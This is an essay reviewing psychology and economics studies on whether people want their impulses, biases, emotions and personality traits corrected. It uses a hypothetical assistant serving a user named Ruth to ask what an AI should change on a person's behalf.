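*Compass* (2026) applies a similar idea to a real feed of short videos, YouTube Shorts. It is a browser extension that prompts people to reflect while they scroll and keeps adjusting the feed to the preferences they express. Earlier tools made people leave the feed to set their preferences, and people often overlooked or forgot the tools. Compass adjusts the feed continuously because recommendations that follow behaviour alone may drift away from what people want on reflection.

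How a system asks people what they want also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from an interview about what each participant wanted. Participants preferred the interview feed to the baseline 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time. When a structured manual procedure replaced the interview, the split was 33% to 28%, a difference that could easily be chance.

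In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, and the results resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than a random ordering did. Engagement ranking was therefore a worse guide to what they said they wanted than no information at all. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) had found a milder mismatch on Twitter, where users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement algorithm selected for them. In that study, ranking by stated preferences reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have given people more of what they already agreed with. The young adults' own feeds contained similar amounts of material from each side of the political divide.

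Other field experiments have changed feeds to serve the designers' ideals. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes an experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit that tested five alternative rankings. One promoted posts that both Republicans and Democrats approved of, and another added news from ideologically diverse sources. Those may be good goals, but they don't measure what each user would ideally read.

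### Paying to be stopped

People can tell a researcher that they would ideally read about pensions without giving anything up. Economists therefore look at whether people will accept a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalizes their own later choices. Three field experiments offered people real commitment devices.

Ashraf and colleagues offered 710 of the Philippine bank's clients an account that locked their money away until a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the only reasons to open one were the lock and any help that came from naming a savings goal. Carrera and colleagues offered members of the American gym a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults and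 gave some of them an app that enforced daily time limits they set for their own phones. Any change to the limits took effect the next day.

| | Locked savings: Ashraf and colleagues | Gym contracts: Carrera and colleagues | Phone limits: Allcott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 28% of those offered | 64%, 49% and 32% for 8, 12 and 16 visits | 78% set binding limits and kept using them to the final weeks |
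| Price | Access to their own money | The risk of losing a free $80 | $4.20 on average for three weeks' access |
| Effect | Savings up 411 pesos (about $8) after a year, or 81 percentage points | About 3.5 more visits in four weeks under the 12-visit contract | Use of social media and browsers down 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks |
| Shortfall | Half the accounts never grew past the opening deposit | 35% of takers missed their target | No significant gain in an index of well-being |

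The savings effect is less certain than it looks. The 411 pesos are the difference between clients offered the lock and clients the bank left alone. Bank staff also visited a third group and encouraged them to save in their ordinary accounts. On average, clients offered the lock did not save significantly more than that group, though more of them increased their savings.

Owners renewed 109 of the 110 locked accounts that reached their date, leaving the money in. These renewals may not show strong support for the restriction among people who had tried it, because many of the accounts held only the 100-peso opening deposit and so took little resolve to renew.

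People can also choose a restriction that is too weak to work. In *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers chose their own instalment plans and penalties for missing a payment. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% defaulted and lost money. They may have defaulted because they had set the penalties too low to overcome the impulse.

### Confusion and the wish to please

Carrera and colleagues suspected that some people accept commitment contracts for reasons unrelated to self-control, so they also offered gym members contracts to go less. Members could take $80 outright, or $80 only if they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose the conditional payment, depending on the threshold. Nearly half of those who had accepted a contract to go more also accepted the contract to go less at the same threshold.

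It is hard to think of a wish about exercise that would explain both choices. Members who expected many visits thought they would probably meet the first kind of contract and probably not the second, so they had not simply misread the question. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them or felt some social pressure to accept. If an assistant asked Ruth whether she would like help with her late-night reading, she might say yes for either reason.

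A second test supports the same conclusion. Carrera and colleagues told some members how often they had been to the gym and that people there tended to overestimate their future visits. Take-up of the contracts fell by 8 percentage points, when it should have risen if people took them because they knew their own weakness. The 12-visit contract also increased visits about as much among people who had not wanted it but received it anyway (4.0 visits) as among those who had wanted it (3.5 visits). Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the contracts were worse off by an average of $8 to $19, depending on the visit threshold.

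But a different measure showed that members did want to exercise more. Carrera and colleagues asked them how much they would pay for a bonus on each visit. Members expected to go about 13 times with a $1 bonus, which would earn them about $13, but they were willing to pay $18.30 for it. Some of the excess looks like social pressure, since even people who expected no change in their visits valued the $1 bonus too highly. After leaving out that first dollar, the researchers still found that members valued each extra visit by their future selves at $1.78. The reminder about past attendance also increased demand for the bonuses, but not for the contracts.

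Allcott and colleagues argue that these doubts apply less to their phone limits. The gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, while the phone users continued to set and keep limits for twelve weeks. People who showed signs of poor self-control on other measures were also more likely to use the limits. This is good evidence that many users really wanted them. However, the surveys had guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had less effect.

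They also estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of their participants' use of social media and browsers, but this varies widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said at the start that they did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones. A limit imposed on everyone would therefore restrict many people who have little trouble with self-control.

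### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

Most feeds still learn from what people do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how this can go wrong even if a company's only goal is to make its users happy.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a planning self. The planner decides whether to open the app. Each item is worth v̄ to her on average until she has had enough, and after each one there is a probability q that she still wants more. The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen. With probability p, it moves on to the next item before the planner can decide whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and compare it to the pull of potato chips. Each item also costs the planner W, the value of what she could have done with the time.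 On average, then:

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

planner's gain = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the planner wanted. The second covers the overrun, when she has had enough but the impulsive self carries on. If her expected gain is negative, she doesn't open the app. Suppose that W is 1, v̄ is 2 and q is 0.8, and that the company makes its content steadily more moreish:

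| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | Planner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away; a visit would last 14) | 0 (a visit would give −4) |

A company that tracked only session length would seem to be succeeding until the user quit. It could not detect the problem from that measure, because better content also lengthens sessions at first. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 8/9, the user also sees nine items, but her gain is 9 instead of 1.

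Moreishness can be good for the planner, since content that grabs people can also be worth more to them. If v̄ rises with p, for example as 2 + 0.8p, the planner's gain grows from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, then declines. An assistant that removed everything with immediate appeal from Ruth's feed would leave her worse off by the planner's standard.

Impulses are only one of the distortions in behavioural data. Morewedge and colleagues point out that people save more for retirement when the deductions come out of future raises than when they reduce present income. An algorithm trained on their behaviour would infer that they like to save under the first arrangement but not under the second. Morewedge and colleagues suggest models that combine behaviour with stated preferences rather than relying on stated preferences alone, because people often cannot explain their own preferences.

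An outside attempt to correct an impulse can backfire while the feed keeps learning from behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign of sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night viewing on a large short-video platform. Both late-night and overall use rose and stayed higher, probably because the campaign gave the recommender new information about what would hold people's attention.

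### Enjoyment and respectability

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly choose to count only the planner's gain as the user's welfare. Someone who likes her evenings of trash television could reasonably object. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people enjoyed the articles they actually wanted to read more than the ones they ideally wanted to read. The difference was half a point on a seven-point scale, larger than the difference in how well spent they thought their time was. Morewedge and colleagues mention people who value learning about the economy and the climate but feel that entertainment and sports news is all they can manage after work. For them, light reading may be a sensible choice. Allcott and colleagues write in their policy brief that people can use a product more than they would like and still get substantial value from it.

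Stated ideals may also partly reflect a wish for social approval. Asking people what they would IDEALLY read, in capitals, encourages a respectable answer, and Khambatta and colleagues did not test how much of the difference came from that. The closest evidence is from the gym study, where social pressure may have led people to accept contracts they had little use for. But a wish to look good doesn't explain well why people kept limits on their own phones for twelve weeks.

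Relying only on enjoyment is no safer, because people may also enjoy a chatbot that flatters them. We also cannot tell from ratings whether Ruth's ideal is her real preference.

Some people seem to want to choose when their impulses are overruled. *SwitchTube* (2026) tested a version of YouTube with a Focus mode, for keeping to what they came to do, and an Explore mode, for browsing. People who could switch between the two were more satisfied than with either mode alone. They also felt more in control, and closer to their goals, than with Explore alone. Focus alone scored higher than Explore alone on all three measures, even though people spent slightly longer in it (a median of 145 minutes, against 117), so they apparently weren't judging the modes by how much time they saved.

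If Ruth can use a switch at any moment, she can use it at eleven at night, when the impulse is strongest. The phone limits dealt with this by delaying every change until the next day. With the same delay, Ruth could still have her furious stories, but she would have to ask for them the day before.

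## Do people want their biases corrected once they see them?

A day's delay can protect Ruth from a late-night impulse that passes by breakfast, but not from a constant bias. If she always weighs a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain, there is no calmer version of her for the assistant to consult. Before she could want the bias corrected, she would have to notice it and regard it as an error, and even then she might prefer to keep it. Psychologists have mostly studied noticing a bias, regarding it as an error, and wanting it corrected in separate experiments and with different biases.

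### Noticing a bias

People find biases easier to see in others than in themselves. In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and two colleagues named this the "bias blind spot", after finding that people thought themselves less prone to a range of common biases than the average American. One explanation is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. As Morewedge explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, an employer who wonders whether she hired fairly searches her memory for a thought about race or sex, finds none and concludes that she hired on merit. But bias often works through associations that she can't observe, so she would probably find nothing even if she was biased. She can't search a colleague's thoughts, so she looks at whom he hired, and if they are all white men, she concludes that he was biased.

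An algorithm trained on the employer's decisions would let her examine her own record the way she examines her colleague's. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments on this idea. Participants rated Uber drivers on qualities such as driving skill, or said how likely they would be to rent an Airbnb listing. They saw relevant details, such as star ratings, and one detail that should not have mattered. This was either a photograph that revealed the driver's age, sex and attractiveness or a name that suggested the Airbnb host was black or white.

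The researchers then showed each participant a summary of ratings, presented either as her own or as the work of an algorithm trained on hers. They named a bias that might have affected the ratings and asked her how much it had. Participants saw more bias in the ratings attributed to the algorithm than in those presented as their own. In some of the experiments there was no algorithm and the ratings attributed to it were the participant's own, so the ratings themselves can't explain the difference.

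The result held when participants could earn a bonus for matching the verdict of someone else who had seen the same ratings, and it held among participants from the group that the bias disfavours. Participants saw as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in other people's, so they were not being especially hard on machines. They also thought the algorithm had been no more influenced by star ratings than they had, so they did not see it as more easily swayed in general. The participants with the largest blind spots were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm.

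In a final experiment, participants saw their own ratings and could correct them. Those who believed an algorithm had produced the ratings made more corrections, which reduced the bias in the ratings. People evidently disown some biases once they see them. But these were biases of race, age, sex and looks, which few people would defend in front of a researcher, and the researchers had pointed them out. The participants also gave up nothing by correcting a summary afterwards.

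It is also hard to count these corrections as endorsements, because a participant who corrected "the algorithm" had not admitted that her own judgement needed correcting. Boston University's article suggests that people find bias in an algorithm less threatening because they can blame the machine. Ruth might gladly remove a bias from her assistant's model of her and still make the same biased choices when choosing for herself.

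An assistant could also give her new biases without her noticing. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with both an accurate algorithm and a biased one. The biased algorithm made them more biased by as much as the accurate one made them more accurate, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

### Knowing better and choosing the same

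People sometimes follow an intuition even though they recognize that it is mistaken, which psychologists call acquiescence. Many theories of reasoning exclude this possibility by assuming that anyone who detects an error will correct it. In *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, Walco and Risen (2017) looked for people who acknowledged that their intuition was faulty but followed it anyway, to their own detriment.

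In the first of Walco and Risen's four studies, 201 people chose a tray from which to draw one marble, and a red marble won $3. Tray A held 10 red marbles and 90 white ones, and tray B held 1 red marble and 8 white ones. Tray B gave the better chance of winning, about 11% compared with 10%, but ten winning marbles can feel like better odds than one. Walco and Risen asked people which tray felt more likely to produce a red marble, which one they should choose on purely rational grounds, and which one they wanted to draw from. A control group chose between 1 red marble in 10 and 1 in 9, so that neither tray had more red marbles.

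When asked to reason, 190 of the 201 participants named the better tray. People chose the worse tray more often when it held ten red marbles than when it held one. Among the 190 who had named the better tray, though, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance, and Walco and Risen call this study only suggestive.

Their second study is more convincing. One of three envelopes held $5. Some participants picked an envelope and wrote their name on it, and the experimenter then offered to exchange it for the other two. Accepting raised the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. The control group had no envelope of their own and chose between a random one and the other two. Of the 150 participants, 118 knew that two envelopes were better than one. Even among these, people who had written their name on an envelope were more likely to settle for one than people who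 had not.

In the third study, blackjack players who held 13 against a dealer's 4 tended to feel that they should take another card, although standing gave them a better chance. Many more people took a card with this hand than with a second hand, where standing was better by the same margin but also felt right. This was true even among players who had just said that standing was the rational choice.

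The fourth study used American football, where a team on its last attempt to advance the ball can try once more or kick it away. In the main group of 205 people, 81 felt kicking was better but recognized from the figures that trying again was more likely to win the game. More than half of the 81 chose to kick. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*, between 30% and just over 50% of the people with faulty intuitions followed them anyway across the four studies.

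These rates look high beside those in an experiment with riddles. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, gave 1,753 British residents eight riddles with tempting wrong answers. In one, Mary's father has five daughters, four of them named Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and participants had to name the fifth. The tempting answer is Nunu, but the right one is Mary. Participants then unexpectedly got a second chance at the same riddles. They corrected an estimated 11% of their errors without feedback, and 98% after reading the right answer and an explanation.

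Some participants also had to sort ten words into categories each time they changed an answer. With this chore, they corrected 93% of their errors after an explanation and 7% without one. Sirota and colleagues think people weigh up whether a correction is worth the trouble, roughly as follows:

value of correcting = (chance of reaching the right answer × value of being right) − cost of the effort

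An explanation raises the chance of reaching the right answer to nearly 1, and the chore adds to the effort of correcting an error. On this account, it can be sensible to leave a small error alone. But effort can't explain why people didn't choose the better tray of marbles, since drawing from either tray is equally easy.

A likelier difference is that the wrong answer to a riddle stops being tempting once the riddle is explained. "Nunu" no longer feels right once you have seen that the father is Mary's father, but the ten red marbles still look like good odds after you have done the division. Walco told the Association for Psychological Science much the same, and added that people may acquiesce to an intuition more readily when they can convince themselves that their case is special. That belief may even have been reasonable in the football study, because a figure for the average team need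 not hold for a particular one, but it can't justify the choice in the marble study.

Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi (2021), in *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition*, found acquiescence in all four of their studies, but its extent depended on features of the problem and on how reflective the participants were.

These findings don't show whether people who acquiesce would object to help. Walco and Risen did not ask anyone whether she would like someone else to make the exchange for her. The control group's choices fit two explanations. A person who keeps her envelope may be protecting herself from the regret of having given the $5 away, which is a reason people also had for breaking choice axioms on purpose. Or she may find the exchange hard to make and might be relieved if someone had arranged it before she wrote her name on the envelope.

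### Optimism that people recommend

People who draw from the worse tray don't claim it is better. But many people think their judgements should be biased towards optimism.

*Prescribed Optimism* (Armor, Massey and Sackett, 2008) asked 383 people to imagine someone making an investment, applying for an academic award, undergoing surgery or giving a dinner party. One group said what kind of prediction would be best for that person to make, on a scale from −4 (extremely pessimistic) through 0 (accurate) to +4 (extremely optimistic). A second group said what the person would actually predict, and a third said what they themselves would predict.

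The first group recommended optimism, with an average of 1.12. Their most common answer was "moderately optimistic", at 32.3%, compared with 17.7% for "accurate". The other two groups both averaged 0.82. People therefore recognized that predictions tend to be too optimistic, and thought they should be even more optimistic. Even participants who scored as pessimists on a personality test recommended optimism. Investment was a partial exception, since people recommended optimism there too, but no more than they expected to find.

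Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, suspected that people recommend optimism only when they think it will improve someone's performance. They used the same four situations but gave participants the true odds. In one, Jane has invested in a new business with a 65% chance of success, and participants said what she should think her chance was. Participants then answered twice more, first supposing that she had important decisions to make based on the figure, then supposing that she needed motivation to work hard.

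When the person needed motivation, the 80 participants recommended, on average, that she believe the odds were 8.2 percentage points higher than they were. When she had decisions to make, the recommended belief was only 1.9 points too high, which was not reliably different from the truth. A second experiment, with 83 people, had participants estimate the true odds themselves, in case those in the first had doubted the figures they were given. The pattern was the same, with recommendations 12.8 points too high for motivation and 2.6 for decisions.

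An optimistic belief could be accurate if holding it raised the chance of success enough. In another experiment by Tenney and colleagues, participants thought the effect would be small. With a benchmark of 70%, they estimated that believing in an 85% chance, which is 15 points too optimistic, would raise the chance of success by 3.4 points for a person with a good deal of control over the outcome and by 0.5 points for a person with little. They thought pessimism would have a larger effect. Believing in a 55% chance would lower the chance of success by 9.7 points for the person with control and by 6.5 points for the person with little, though lost effort can hardly explain the second drop.

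To find out whether optimism works, Tenney and colleagues told randomly chosen people that they would probably do well on a test and told others that they would probably do badly. The messages did change what people expected of themselves. Other participants, who knew about the messages, predicted the results:

| Test | Actual scores: told they would do well / badly | Predicted scores: told they would do well / badly |
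|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 42.7% / 39.4% | 60.7% / 46.5% |
| Mathematics | 45.3% / 44.0% | 67.3% / 54.9% |
| Finding Waldo in 12 crowded pictures | 5.6 / 5.3 found | 8.1 / 6.1 found |

None of the differences in actual scores was statistically significant. Optimism did make people persist: those who expected to find Waldo searched for 15.0 minutes, compared with 12.4 for the others. But the longer search barely improved their results. These were short tests, and persistence might help more over the years it takes to build a business. Still, people seem to approve of optimism partly because they overestimate what it achieves.

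Some of the apparent approval of optimism also comes from the word "optimistic". Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, tested two wordings of the question on 331 American students. In one case, Lisa has written a paper that might win an award, and she can no longer change it. When asked, in Armor and colleagues' terms, whether she should be optimistic or pessimistic, students gave an optimistic answer 53% of the time. When asked whether she should overestimate or underestimate her chances, they recommended overestimating only 20% of the time, and on average they leaned towards underestimating.

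In a later study by the same team, 208 students answered a version of both questions about each case. Of these, 151 recommended both feeling optimistic and making an estimate that was accurate or too low for at least one case. The combination makes sense if "optimistic" means something like "hopeful", because people can feel hopeful without believing anything false about the odds.

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. People in Miller and colleagues' cases had little or no control over the outcome, so overconfidence could not have motivated them. Tenney and colleagues' participants saw the true figure and still recommended a higher one for someone who had work to do. People seem to approve of beliefs that serve a particular purpose. When there is no work left to do, that purpose may be to soften a disappointment, which is one of Miller and colleagues' explanations for why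 students advised Lisa to set her estimate too low.

### Believing the best of people

People approve of optimism, which is supposed to benefit the optimist, but they also approve of biased beliefs that they think are owed to someone else. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) illustrates this with Jane and Elizabeth Bennet, two sisters in *Pride and Prejudice*. They have the same evidence about their acquaintance Miss Bingley, but Jane thinks better of her than Elizabeth does. Some philosophers would say that both sisters could be justified, for example if Jane is the closer friend and so owes Miss Bingley more.

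Cusimano and Lombrozo found that ordinary people reason in a similar way about everyday situations, and that they demand less evidence for a belief that would do moral good than for one that might do moral harm. Sometimes people also treat the good a belief would do as a reason to hold it, whatever the evidence, and recommend it to others for that reason.

Only the second of these, recommending a belief because it is kind, clearly approves of a bias, since it asks for the evidence to count for less than it should. A juror who demands strong evidence before she believes that a defendant is guilty may still estimate the probability of guilt accurately. She has set a high bar for acting on that estimate because a wrongful conviction would be terrible. Cusimano and Lombrozo argue that their results were the first to show people knowingly approving of a bias, which earlier research on optimism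 had not shown.

Participants also took closeness into account, judging that a husband had a greater obligation to be optimistic than a friend with the same evidence. This finding comes from two of the experiments, which had 1,254 participants in total and are described in *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. Cusimano told the site that people's friends and family might want them "to be biased in their favor".

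Recommending loyalty to others is easy, so it matters whether people also endorse it in themselves. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) reports that they do. Participants held morally desirable beliefs for which they thought they lacked evidence, and felt justified in holding them. They were aware of at least this bias, so an algorithm that showed them how far their beliefs departed from the evidence would have given them information they already had.

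### What a uniform correction would get wrong

Suppose the assistant finds three biases in Ruth's record. She passes over holiday flats whose hosts have foreign names. She keeps her savings in cash, although she agrees that shares would probably earn more over twenty-five years. She is also more confident than she should be that her brother will do his part for their mother.

Ruth would probably disown the first bias if she saw it, and the assistant would do well to show it to her. If it silently reranked the flats instead, her bookings would be fairer, but she would still have the bias when choosing a tenant or a colleague without its help.

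The savings case is harder because she already knows what the assistant would tell her. Another chart would help if she had misread the facts, as with the riddle, but her mistake is more like choosing the tray with ten red marbles. If the assistant bought shares anyway, it would treat a choice she made with the facts in front of her as an oversight. It could instead ask whether she would like next year's savings to go into shares, and she could still refuse. Asking before she comes to think of that money as safe would be like offering someone the two envelopes before she has put her name on one.

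People often approve of biases like Ruth's confidence in her brother. While she is deciding whether their mother can manage without paid care, she needs the real odds that he will turn up, and most of Tenney and colleagues' participants would presumably want her to have them. But once she has decided to ring him, knowing them might only make her give up sooner. She may also feel that a sister ought to think well of her brother, in which case an assistant that kept reminding her of his record would be correcting something she regards as loyalty.

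The assistant could use accurate odds in its own planning without pressing them on her. For example, it could book a carer on terms that allow cancellation at short notice, without trying to change her opinion of her brother. But this arrangement serves her well only if she has good reasons for approving of it. If she stays hopeful because she thinks hope will make the conversation go well, she may be overrating its effect, as the people who predicted the test scores did. Seeing those scores might change how she thinks about her optimism, though Tenney and colleagues did not test whether people change their minds in this way.

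## Do people want their fears, feelings and character changed?

An assistant can remove a bias from its model of Ruth without changing Ruth herself. To make her slower to anger or less afraid of shares, it would have to change her, or at least act for the person she would be after the change. Psychologists have asked people which of their traits they would like to change, which they would take a pill to change, and which emotions they want to feel. None of these studies involved an AI. Answers about pills and self-improvement goals are indirect evidence of what people would let an assistant do, because someone may be happy to work on her temper but not want an assistant to act as if she were already calmer.

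### Most people want to be calmer

*Do People's Desires to Change Their Personality Traits Vary With Age?* (Hudson and Fraley, 2016) surveyed 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70 about the "Big Five", the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability (a low tendency to worry and get upset). At every age, at least 78% of people wanted more of each trait. Older people were slightly less likely to want to change, and wanted slightly smaller changes.

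So most people would like to be less anxious, and Ruth, who has never asked herself whether she would rather be less afraid of shares, would quite possibly say yes if the assistant asked. But people can express a wish on a questionnaire without giving anything up or agreeing to any particular way of fulfilling it.

### Refusing the pill

People become much choosier when the change comes from a drug. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive abilities. Participants rated how fundamental 19 traits are to who someone is. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* lists the traits from least to most fundamental. It starts with reflexes and rote memory and ends with empathy and kindness. Skills such as mathematics and concentration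 come in the first half, and emotional and social traits come in the second.

People were much more reluctant to take a pill to improve traits they considered more fundamental. They were more willing to improve their concentration than their social comfort. Most of the traits an assistant might want to change in Ruth are in the second half of the list, where relaxation is thirteenth and mood is sixteenth.

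The economist Robin Hanson took the result to mean that people don't want to improve the traits they identify with. In *Improved Cores Unwanted*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he suspected that they treat their most important beliefs the same way. Philosophy, et cetera's *Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)* (2009) objects that refusing a pill is different from refusing to improve. In the first study, people could give one of three answers about each trait: they would take a pill to improve it, they wished it were better but would not take a pill, or they did not wish to improve it. People who had no wish to improve accounted for 25% of the reluctance, and this share was only mildly related to how fundamental the trait was rated. Fear of changing who they fundamentally were accounted for 40%, and this share rose almost in step with those ratings.

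Hanson conceded the point in the comments, but regretted that the researchers had not asked about any other means of improvement. A later experiment compared two means of changing a child. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement* describes a 13-year-old who bullies another student and is offered a programme to increase empathy. In one version the programme involves taking a pill, and in the other it involves playing a video game. According to the summary in *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, the 293 American participants disapproved of biomedical moral improvement but were open to the non-biomedical kind.

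Rehearsing a difficult conversation with Ruth, or starting her with a very small investment, is more like the video game than the pill, because she would take part in the change and could stop. It is less clear how people would regard an assistant that chose her news stories to make her calmer over several months. That involves no drug, but she might not notice it, and neither experiment tested such a change.

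### A matter of wording

In another study, Riis and colleagues advertised a drug with slogans that presented it as either enhancing or enabling a person's fundamental self. The "enabling" slogans made people more interested in a drug for a fundamental trait and eliminated the preference for changing less fundamental traits.

The effect may occur because people object to becoming someone else but not to removing whatever keeps them from being themselves. Experiments on the "true self" examine this idea directly. Or the pleasant wording alone may have changed people's answers, which would make those answers a poor basis for altering anyone. An assistant could describe the same programme to Ruth as "making you less fearful" or as "helping you invest like the sensible person you are". If she would accept the second description but refuse the first, the designers have learned little about whether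 she wants the programme.

Some people would refuse enhancement whatever the benefit. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) presented a nationally representative sample of 5,556 Americans with technologies that differed at random in what they improved, how they worked, what they were for, how risky they were and whether the change was heritable. About 28% would not adopt the technology at any level of benefit, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for human enhancement technologies* (2026). Presenting the technology as an enhancement accounted for far more of this refusal than its risk did. These people's objection seems to be a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. An assistant that weighed "Ruth's dislike of being altered" against higher returns would badly misjudge them.

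Most people who would never adopt such a technology did not want to forbid it to others, and most who would adopt it still wanted strict regulation. Riis and colleagues had similarly found that people's moral approval of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

Another survey, *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair with brain stimulation* (2018), also found that approval was related to willingness. Its 894 respondents were more willing to use technology to repair other people's abilities than their own, and were especially willing to enhance or repair functions close to the core of another person's identity. The paper calls this altruistic. A designer who asked the public what an assistant should do for "a person like Ruth" might therefore hear approval for changes that the same people would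 refuse for themselves.

### Calmer before kinder

People considered kindness and empathy the two most fundamental traits, so their reluctance to take a pill to increase them might only show that they want to become kind by their own efforts. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people, without mentioning pills, to rate their own personality traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well to rate the participants' traits and say how much they wanted the participants to change.

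People and their acquaintances both wanted less change in the person's morally relevant traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This was true even after Sun and Goodwin controlled for how much of each trait the person already had. People generally wanted to improve most where they rated themselves worst, but this relationship was weaker for moral traits. Acquaintances wanted changes similar to those people wanted for themselves, but smaller.

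This is consistent with the finding that at least 78% of people want to be more agreeable, because people can want to be somewhat kinder but want much more strongly to stop worrying.

Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's In It for Me?*, ran four preregistered studies in Britain, with between 110 and 303 participants each, to find out why people neglect moral improvement. People saw fewer faults in their own moral character, and they expected moral improvement to do less for their well-being. They thought becoming more moral would make them better off, but that becoming less anxious or more sociable would do more for their happiness, and becoming more intelligent or efficient would do more to help them achieve their goals. The neglect was not explained by how hard people thought moral traits were to change, or by how causally central they thought the traits were, meaning roughly how much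 else about a person depends on them.

People's reasons for refusing pills may therefore not apply to ordinary self-improvement. Fear of losing themselves explains much of their reluctance to take a drug that would change a fundamental trait. They seem to give moral improvement low priority because of how they expect it to affect their happiness, and because they already think fairly well of their own character.

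Yudkowsky proposed following the wishes of people as they would like to be. Judging by these studies, most people would first ask to be calmer and more productive. If an assistant let Ruth decide which of her traits to idealize, it might remove her dread of talking to her brother but not any unfairness in how she divides their mother's care between the two of them. People who want an idealized self to be morally better need a separate argument, because that goal doesn't follow from the priorities people report.

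### Keeping a painful memory

People who want to be less anxious in general may still want to keep a fear that came from a particular experience. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus asked people to imagine such a case. In Gravitz's retelling, *My spotless mind*, you manage a café and are walking home through a park with the evening's takings when a man stabs and robs you. At the hospital, a doctor offers you a pill that will weaken your memory of the attack and the fear it causes, and protect you against post-traumatic stress disorder. More than 80% of nearly 1,000 people said they would refuse the pill, and 46% thought nobody should have the choice.

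*The Future of the Past* (Saletan, 2010) reports a similar survey by Loftus in which 14% of people would have taken the drug, though nearly half wanted the right to take it. The result surprised Loftus, who decided she would take it herself. She went on looking for a scenario or information that would persuade people, but they kept saying no.

In *Attitudes about memory dampening drugs depend on context and country*, Newman, Berkowitz and colleagues (2011) asked Americans and New Zealanders to imagine being attacked, either on the way home from managing a restaurant or while serving as a soldier on a peacekeeping mission. Participants were mostly unfavourable to a drug to dampen the memory, but Americans who imagined being soldiers were more in favour of having access than Americans who imagined being civilians.

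The attacks were hypothetical, and people who have lived with flashbacks for a year might answer differently. People may also have refused for reasons other than wanting to keep their fear. Propranolol, the blood-pressure drug used in most of this research, mainly dulls the emotion attached to a memory, but Saletan notes that it also dulls the facts, though less. A victim might refuse it so that they can be a convincing witness.

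Even a drug that left the facts of a memory intact would change people's choices as well as their feelings. *Memory-Modulation* points out that a memory without its emotional charge has less influence on a person's preferences, intentions and choices. The café manager would remember the stabbing in detail but might walk home through the park again. If Ruth's fear of shares comes from her father's losses in a crash, removing that fear would change what she does with her savings, even if she remembered everything that happened to him.

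### Wanting to be afraid

Some people want to feel fear because they find it useful. *Choosing To Be Afraid* (Tamir and Ford, 2009) found that people preferred to increase their fear when their next task was to prevent something bad from happening. They wanted fear more than excitement or anger, and the preference disappeared when the task called for approaching something good or confronting someone. The same person could therefore want to be afraid for one task and not for the next.

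An unpleasant mood may be more useful to some people than to others. Tamir (2005) cites an experiment on how quickly people tell good things from bad. Compared with people low in neuroticism, the tendency to worry, people high in it did this faster in a negative mood than in a neutral one.

*Emotion and Emotion Preferences in Daily Life* (Vanderlind, Everaert and colleagues, 2022) followed people aged 18 to 30 in the New Haven area for 14 days, repeatedly recording what they felt and what they wanted to feel. More anxious people reported a stronger preference for anxiety than less anxious people did. The comparison is between people, so it doesn't show that the more anxious people preferred anxiety to calm.

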